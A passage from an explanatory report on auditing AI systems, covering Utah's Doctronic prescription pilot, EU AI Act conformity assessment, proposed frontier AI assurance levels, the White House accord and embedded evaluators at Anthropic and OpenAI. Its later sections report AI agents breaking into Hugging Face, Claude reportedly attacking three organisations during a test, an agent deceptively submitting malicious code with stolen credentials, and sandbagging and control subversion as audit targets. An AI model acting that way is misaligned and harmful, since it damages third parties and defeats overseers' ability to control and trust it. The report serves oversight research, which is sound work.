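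The state can impose new safeguards, demand a plan to fix a problem or end the agreement at any time. Utah Department of Commerce officials told the medical board that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. But the benchmarks contain no numbers, so officials would have to decide case by case what counts as missing them, as Amsterdam's alderman did.

A good reason to leave officials some discretion is that a single death from an obvious drug interaction should stop the programme immediately, whatever the score. Officials have also used their discretion cautiously so far, keeping the pilot in stage one for at least seven months and proposing tighter rules for the riskier drugs. A numerical alarm would still be useful as a minimum, because it would require the state to act even if the officials in charge had changed or wanted the pilot to succeed.

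The need for such a rule will grow as Doctronic changes the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. The referrals they found too cautious made up 87 of every 1,000 requests in the five-month results. If the AI started approving them all, about one renewal in nine would be of a kind it never recommended in stage one. Physicians should review those renewals before release, as they did for the first 250 patients, but the agreement doesn't require it.

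## The EU AI Act: checks before and after a system is sold

Whereas Utah agreed its checks with one company, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets checks by law for whole categories of AI system. As Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, the obligations depend on how risky a system is. Most of the checks concern high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the rest fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

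In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes employment, as the National Law Review confirms, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Older systems have more time to comply. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the high-risk duties until its provider significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

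### From design to sale

Suppose a company wants to start selling a tool in 2028 that ranks job applicants. *Article 9*, from the European Commission's online copy of the Act, sets out its first duties. The company must identify the tool's risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling it. These tests are the testing layer, and for a tool like this one they will mostly be automated. The article doesn't mention red teaming.

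Setting the threshold first stops a provider from choosing whichever measure makes the results look good. But the provider chooses the threshold, and small differences in its wording can change whether a tool passes. Suppose the tool advances 30% of men and 27% of women in a test, an impact ratio of 0.9. If the threshold is an observed ratio of at least 0.8, the tool passes no matter how few applicants were in the test. If the provider must be 95% confident that the true ratio is above 0.8, it needs about 1,000 men and 1,000 women. With 200 of each, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.69.

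To test for bias, a provider also has to know which groups the applicants belong to, and many of New York's auditors lacked this information. Article 4a, which the July amendment added, lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. The safeguards could make outside checks harder, because the provider can't give other parties access to the data and must delete it after correcting the bias. A third-party auditor would probably have to rely on totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, and the provider might be unable to repeat its own test later.

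Article 11 requires technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, which reviewers can then examine. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

Under Article 12 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act), the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs supply data for the monitoring layer. For the hiring tool, they might contain each applicant's score and the model version that produced it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such records are not enough, because many serious failures come from the way people and software share the work. If recruiters stopped reading applications ranked below the top ten, an ordinary log would show correct scores and no errors.

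Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. These requirements give people a role in the system's operation but don't add a layer to the audit. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, requires two people to confirm a result separately, and EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

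Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but a recruiter with one afternoon for 300 applications will probably follow the ranking anyway.

The rules on overseers are the closest these articles come to requiring domain experts. An experienced recruiter may well be a competent overseer, but the recruiter's job is to use the tool rather than audit it. The articles don't require anyone to ask an occupational psychologist whether the scores predict job performance. Article 9 requires the provider to consider what knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, but the provider can do this without consulting a deployer. A provider could comply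 with these articles without help comparable to that at Changi General Hospital, where medical experts decided what a correct summary was.

### Who assesses the system

Before the sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider |
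| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the safety law for that product requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A public supervisor does the assessment instead for biometric systems that the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

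The provider of the hiring tool therefore assesses its own work. Annex VI, in SpringLex's edition of the Act (2024), sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring are consistent with that documentation. This is an internal document review, and it doesn't require the provider to repeat any test. A notified body also starts from the documents, but it can demand further tests or run its own.

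A provider can also decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system. This exception doesn't cover a tool that ranks applicants, because it profiles people, but it might cover one that only converts CVs to a standard format. The July amendment shortened the registration form, but authorities can still ask to see the provider's reasons.

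The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Capacity is a serious constraint, since one reason given in the amendment for the postponement is that national assessment systems have been set up slowly.

### The missing standards

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general duties into specific tests. For example, a standard for hiring tools could specify whether a test needs 200 applicants or 2,000. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider has met the requirements the standard covers.

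The standards are late, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators gave the delay as another main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They also said the Commission should have supporting measures ready by the new dates. Without standards, each provider has to decide what counts as an "acceptable" risk or an "appropriate" threshold.

The delay increases outside scrutiny of some systems but not others. If no standard or official specification exists for a face recognition system, the provider must go to a notified body. The provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment either way, but has less guidance without them.

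The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin for providers of hiring tools. It has already missed a similar deadline. Its guidance on reporting serious incidents was due on 2 August 2025, but it was still consulting on a draft that September, as it announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

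### After the sale

For the monitoring layer, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 9 connects this layer to the risk assessment by requiring the provider to take the findings into account there. Employers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

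Monitoring will depend on whether employers share their results. Suppose the tool advances 30% of men but only 21% of women, and an employer uses it on 50 men and 50 women. An ordinary significance test on that employer's results would detect the gap less than one time in five. A provider that pooled the results of 20 such employers would detect it more than 99% of the time. But under Article 72 the data only "may be provided by deployers", and under Article 26 employers must inform providers "where relevant". A sensible provider would make regular reporting a condition of sale.

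Employers must keep the logs for at least six months. An employer that deletes them after six months can't compare one annual graduate intake with the next. Many deployers also seem unprepared for these duties. A practitioner writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, repeatedly found deployers that couldn't show how they used and monitored their systems, and some thought this was the vendor's job.

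Article 73 requires the provider to escalate serious incidents to the authorities. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. Illegal discrimination can count as a serious incident, but the deadline only starts when somebody notices it, and a rejected applicant cannot compare how the tool treats men and women.

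Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. The July amendment didn't change that date. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the new dates, so probably no provider has to report yet.

A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3, this includes changes that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affect whether the system complies. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a new operating system, a new software architecture and a new intended purpose as examples. If the company replaced the language model inside its hiring tool without having planned for this in the first assessment, it would probably need a new one.

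Some tools keep learning from the choices employers make. Changes to these tools don't count as substantial if the provider described them in advance. This exception is practical, because a company could hardly repeat the full assessment every week, but it also allows a tool to change a great deal within the limits its provider set. If the applicants change while the tool stays the same, there is no modification, so only monitoring can reveal any resulting problems.

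### Is self-assessment just paperwork?

A critic could say that the provider of a hiring tool chooses which risks to assess, sets the threshold, runs the test and then approves its own documents. Nobody outside the company has to see the tool before employers use it on applicants. The review of the documentation will probably miss whatever the tests miss, so it adds little, and a company could produce a complete file for a bad tool.

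Defenders of the Act can answer that the assessment before sale is only the first check. Employers, incident reports and public authorities provide later ones, and a provider that knows an authority may read its file has a reason to be honest. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The Commission's AI Office will supervise those from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and appoint independent experts. These powers could provide the third-party audit that the hiring tool didn't get before it went on sale.

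The reply is convincing about the powers but less convincing about how often anyone will use them. The provider also runs the monitoring, so that layer is not independent either. Authorities that wait for complaints may receive very few, as New York's authorities did under its hiring law. Any correction also comes after the tool has ranked real applicants.

The high-risk duties have no track record yet, so nobody can tell how often self-assessment will miss a serious fault. From December 2027, authorities could find out by drawing a random sample of self-assessed systems, repeating the providers' tests and publishing how often the results differed. The Commission would need this kind of evidence to decide whether an outside body should assess hiring tools.

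### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 covers the most capable of these, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that they must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities.

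Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

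The code has limited legal force. According to the July amendment, developers can rely on it to help demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A developer that signs the code still accepts more outside testing than the law requires for a hiring tool.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself or through independent experts (Article 92), and to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

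### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement case under these powers concerns incidents during the developers' own testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies.

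The Commission had asked the companies for details, including whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

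Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

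The scope of the exemption may depend on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale. A broad reading would prevent the Commission from acting on harm that a developer causes while testing a model, even though the Act requires that testing to prevent later harm.

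## Assurance levels proposed for frontier AI developers

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable AI models agree to bring in independent evaluators. An outside evaluation could mean prompting a model for three weeks or studying a company's records for several years, and these justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings rather than safety, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

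The proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. It mostly leaves out models that anyone can download. The auditor checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditor examines four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended harmful behaviour; theft of models or data; and social harms, such as addiction to a chatbot.

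### Why the audit covers the whole company

Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the company, the model and the products built on it. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance. They want this because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the whole, a problem they call an abstraction error.

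An auditor might test a company's best-known chatbot but not a version with fewer safeguards that the company runs internally. The chatbot's settings might also change after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when it is part of software that carries out many steps in sequence. A company might also protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

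Hardware records can reveal work that a company hasn't disclosed. Suppose a company's chips can do 1,000 units of computing a month, and reliable records account for 960. The remaining 40 units are an upper limit on hidden work that month. If training a dangerous model takes 200 units, the company can't have trained one secretly in that month, but it could have done so over five such months.

Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how much to trust the other evidence. An internal risk report is less reliable if the person who wrote it was under pressure to approve a release, and staff interviews may be the only way to find that out.

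### What to audit against

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a standard for these audits. For now, they would have auditors assess a company against its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practices, with experts filling the gaps. They would keep the goals of an audit stable but let the tests change, because official standards often take years to revise while AI capabilities change within months.

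The weak point is the company's own policies, which, according to the proposal, often set the bar for unacceptable risk very high and describe safeguards vaguely. A company that has promised little can easily keep its promises, and a more thorough audit would only confirm with more confidence that it had kept them. Letting auditors choose their own metrics, as the proposal recommends, helps but makes companies harder to compare. The proposal also doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

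### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
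| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The company lets the auditor send requests to several versions of it and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also supplies some internal information, such as an organisation chart and written statements about training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red teaming and interviews a few key staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A more skilled tester might still have found such evidence, and the auditor can't tell whether the company does what its documents describe. In some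 other industries, an AAL-1 review wouldn't be thorough enough to count as an audit.

AAL-2 adds partial access to the internal workings of the main systems, along with samples of training data and logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that customers are using the same model the auditor examined. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor could then conclude that the company reported its test results accurately and followed its own rules when it released the model.

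If the company lists 100 internal tests and has misreported five of them, an auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The chance falls to 20% if the company misreported only one test, and to zero if it left that test off the list, so an auditor at this level still has to trust the company not to hide information.

At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model and can examine any system, process or decision. They read internal communications about safety and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They could conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, but could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as one involving tampering with the monitoring equipment.

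AAL-4 is based partly on arms control methods and is meant to work even if a well-funded organisation tries hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice, check tamper-evident logs and take some chips apart to look for interference. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Auditors could then confirm, for example, that a company had kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

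### Which levels are feasible

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. These last two dates are little more than guesses, since they also described AAL-3 as at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as infeasible, at the time.

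The main difficulty is showing that something didn't happen. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in seconds. Auditors also need to see material that companies have good reasons to protect. Some researchers have used secure hardware to run tests without showing the auditor the model or showing the company the questions, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. A simpler approach is to give auditors roughly the access that employees have, as Anthropic has done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

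There are also very few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. They thought the field could probably achieve broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by bringing in people from elsewhere, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest levels.

A rough calculation shows how much the assurance level affects staffing. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing six companies would take 30 person-years, which a workforce of 300 could probably manage alongside its other work. If an AAL-3 audit needed 50 people full-time at each company, auditing the same six companies would occupy all 300 people.

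The proposal would increase the number of auditors by bringing in accounting firms, security testers and academics, with a lead auditor responsible for the combined result. Accreditation would set a minimum standard, with separate endorsements for specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The shortage of domain experts would last longer than the overall shortage of auditors, because an accountant can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Good auditors may also refuse the riskiest systems because they fear lawsuits. The proposal would give auditors some legal protection if they follow good practice, but keep either the auditor or the developer liable for any harm.

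### Findings that expire

Even a thorough audit can become misleading within days if the company changes its system. The proposal therefore matches the type of review to the speed of change:

| What changes | Examples | How auditors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving parts of the company | Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | A deep review, for example once or twice a year |
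| Individual events and decisions | Training runs, releases, further training of a model, incidents | A review triggered by the event |
| Fast-moving parts of the system | Settings, the model's behaviour, patterns of use | Automated checks that record changes and send alerts |

The timing can also depend on risk, so a part of the company that changes slowly may still need frequent review if a failure there would be very dangerous. The lead auditor combines the results because an alert about a model's settings may also indicate a governance problem.

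Each finding comes with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and the kinds of change that would require a new review. After such a change, the finding automatically loses its full status until an auditor reviews it again. A simpler version gives every finding an expiry date. Companies are supposed to warn auditors about changes in advance.

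Information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on conditions staying the same. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no such rule.

### One finding and a change of settings

Suppose an auditor sends a company's chatbot 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. A filter blocks 970 of them, the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30, and 10 get a harmful answer. The auditor reports a failure rate of about 1%. The finding depends on four conditions: the model is version 4, the filter keeps its current threshold, the chatbot can't run code, and customers use the public app.

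Two months later, customers complain that the filter blocks ordinary security work, so the company relaxes it. The filter now blocks only 900 of the 1,000 requests. If the model still refuses two-thirds of the rest, about 33 get a harmful answer, and the failure rate has more than tripled. The model is the same, so an auditor who checked only the version number would see no change. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

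If the auditor has automated access to the company's settings, it receives an alert on the day of the change, and the finding is no longer fully valid. Software then sends the 1,000 requests again. The auditor might have decided beforehand to investigate if 20 or more got a harmful answer, which would happen by chance in about one in 300 reruns at the old failure rate but in more than 99% of reruns at the new rate. The auditor can then publish the higher rate or withdraw the finding, and the company can decide whether to restore the filter.

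An auditor without this access has to test the chatbot from outside, which is less reliable. If the company first relaxes the filter for 5% of accounts and the auditor tests from 20 accounts, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 has the new setting. Some software can detect changes to a model through its public interface, but Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether it could reliably detect a changed filter. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have finished work before the filter changed, and customers could still be relying on the 1% figure.

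Other findings about the company may still be valid. A test of what the model can do with all its filters off doesn't depend on the threshold, so its result still holds. If staff skipped the review this time, the finding that they review every safety change before release would be in doubt, and the auditor should look into how the company made the decision.

It is hard to decide which changes should suspend a finding. If every small adjustment did, the finding might be suspended most of the time, but if only large ones did, the company could weaken the filter in small steps without triggering a review. To prevent this, the auditor should compare each new result with the original 1% rather than with the previous result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review, so each contract would have to define the trigger.

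### State laws

When the proposal came out, American state laws on frontier AI dealt mainly with transparency. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding an audit requirement to laws of this kind, with the same coverage thresholds. A government could also start by requiring audits of the AI systems it buys for health care or defence.

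Either would avoid the problem that careful companies pay for audits while careless ones don't. But existing laws generally require only that a company have safety policies, with few rules about their content. An audit under such a law could confirm that a company had followed a weak policy. The cost of audits might also discourage small companies from launching products.

California's law could still change how developers work elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

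### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four commitments. Each company is to set up controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results and make sure problems get fixed.

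The accord is voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the promises. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate models and fine their providers. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later turning the promises into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

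The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes how the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

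These deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies can hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors will presumably use. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so when the board committees first meet, they could have at most the results of something like an AAL-1 audit. It would be more useful for the auditors to spend January checking whether the draft standards are strict enough.

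The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai raises this objection in Fortune (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) and points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, since one could pay for three weeks of prompts and the other for years of full access. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The objection is still correct, and the assurance levels would partly answer it, because each company could state which level its auditor had reached.

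Some supporters of the proposal have a similar interest. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for AI developers and would see more demand for their work if auditing increased.

### Who pays the auditors and who checks them

The companies that signed the accord will choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to soften a bad finding. Evaluators of AI models also worry that a company could refuse them access to its next model.

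The proposal's safeguards include public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit. An auditor should also not assess controls it designed for a company. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results.

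A limit on how much income an auditor gets from one client would be harder to apply. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15%. If an audit firm worked for all six companies in the accord, earned the same from each and had no other clients, each company would provide about 17% of the firm's income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of clients.

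It would be better if someone other than the audited company paid for the audit. The proposal's options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-risk fields. Insurers are promising because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, although some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. There is little evidence on which option works best, and the proposal doesn't choose one. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire their auditors.

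Somebody also has to check the auditors' work, and the proposal's model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. A similar body for AI would accredit auditors, inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. Its board would not need a government majority, but governments would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation. Singapore's accreditation scheme covers firms that test applications, and testing an application is a much smaller job than auditing a frontier developer.

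Creating such a body would probably require a law, which could take years. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for independent reviews of audit quality. If the companies pay, the reviewers could face the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

The most informative check would be for a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and compare conclusions. A serious disagreement would show that at least one audit was unreliable, though agreement wouldn't prove that both were right, since both auditors could miss the same problem. The six companies could try this with their first audits by letting someone else choose a second firm to repeat a small part of the work.

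## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that signed the White House accord, agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic gave one organisation roughly the access its own employees have, while OpenAI agreed on a limited scope with each of four organisations. METR had spent six days at OpenAI that summer, investigating how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In its report, METR described in unusual detail how a few people and a lot of software divided the work.

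### The two arrangements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

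OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR (six people) | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Duration | "Ongoing", according to the company's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
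| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its first results three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Each assessor at OpenAI has a different job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Goodfire will study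 what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and the role looks more like consulting than a third-party audit.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable". Its staff can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

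The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Transluce has a useful extra safeguard. Its complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

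### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July incident, in which agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work during three visits to OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

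OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed with the team on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. The team couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. It also couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

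The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read them all.

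The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts. It searched them twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. The model wrote an explanation for each passage it picked out and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then wrote reports on the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others.

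The investigators chose what to search for, revised the instructions and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts. Software selected most of those parts, but the team chose some at random and read others that OpenAI's researchers recommended. The software's reports came to more than a thousand pages, which was too much to read. For three of the twelve searches, the team did not have time to review much of the analysis.

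The experts mostly saw what the software had flagged, so they were unlikely to find anything it had missed. But without the software's filtering, they could have read almost none of the material.

### Mistakes by the software

The team caught several mistakes by the model. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, but the model's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

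GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest of sorts, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor to process its confidential records. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem.

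Nobody measured how much the searches missed. The investigators could have estimated this by reading random excerpts and comparing their judgements with the model's. At 20 minutes per 5,000-word excerpt, reading 300 excerpts would take 100 hours, a large part of the team's time on site. Even then, the sample would probably contain no examples of rare behaviour, such as an agent thinking about alerting a person.

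### Checking that the records were complete

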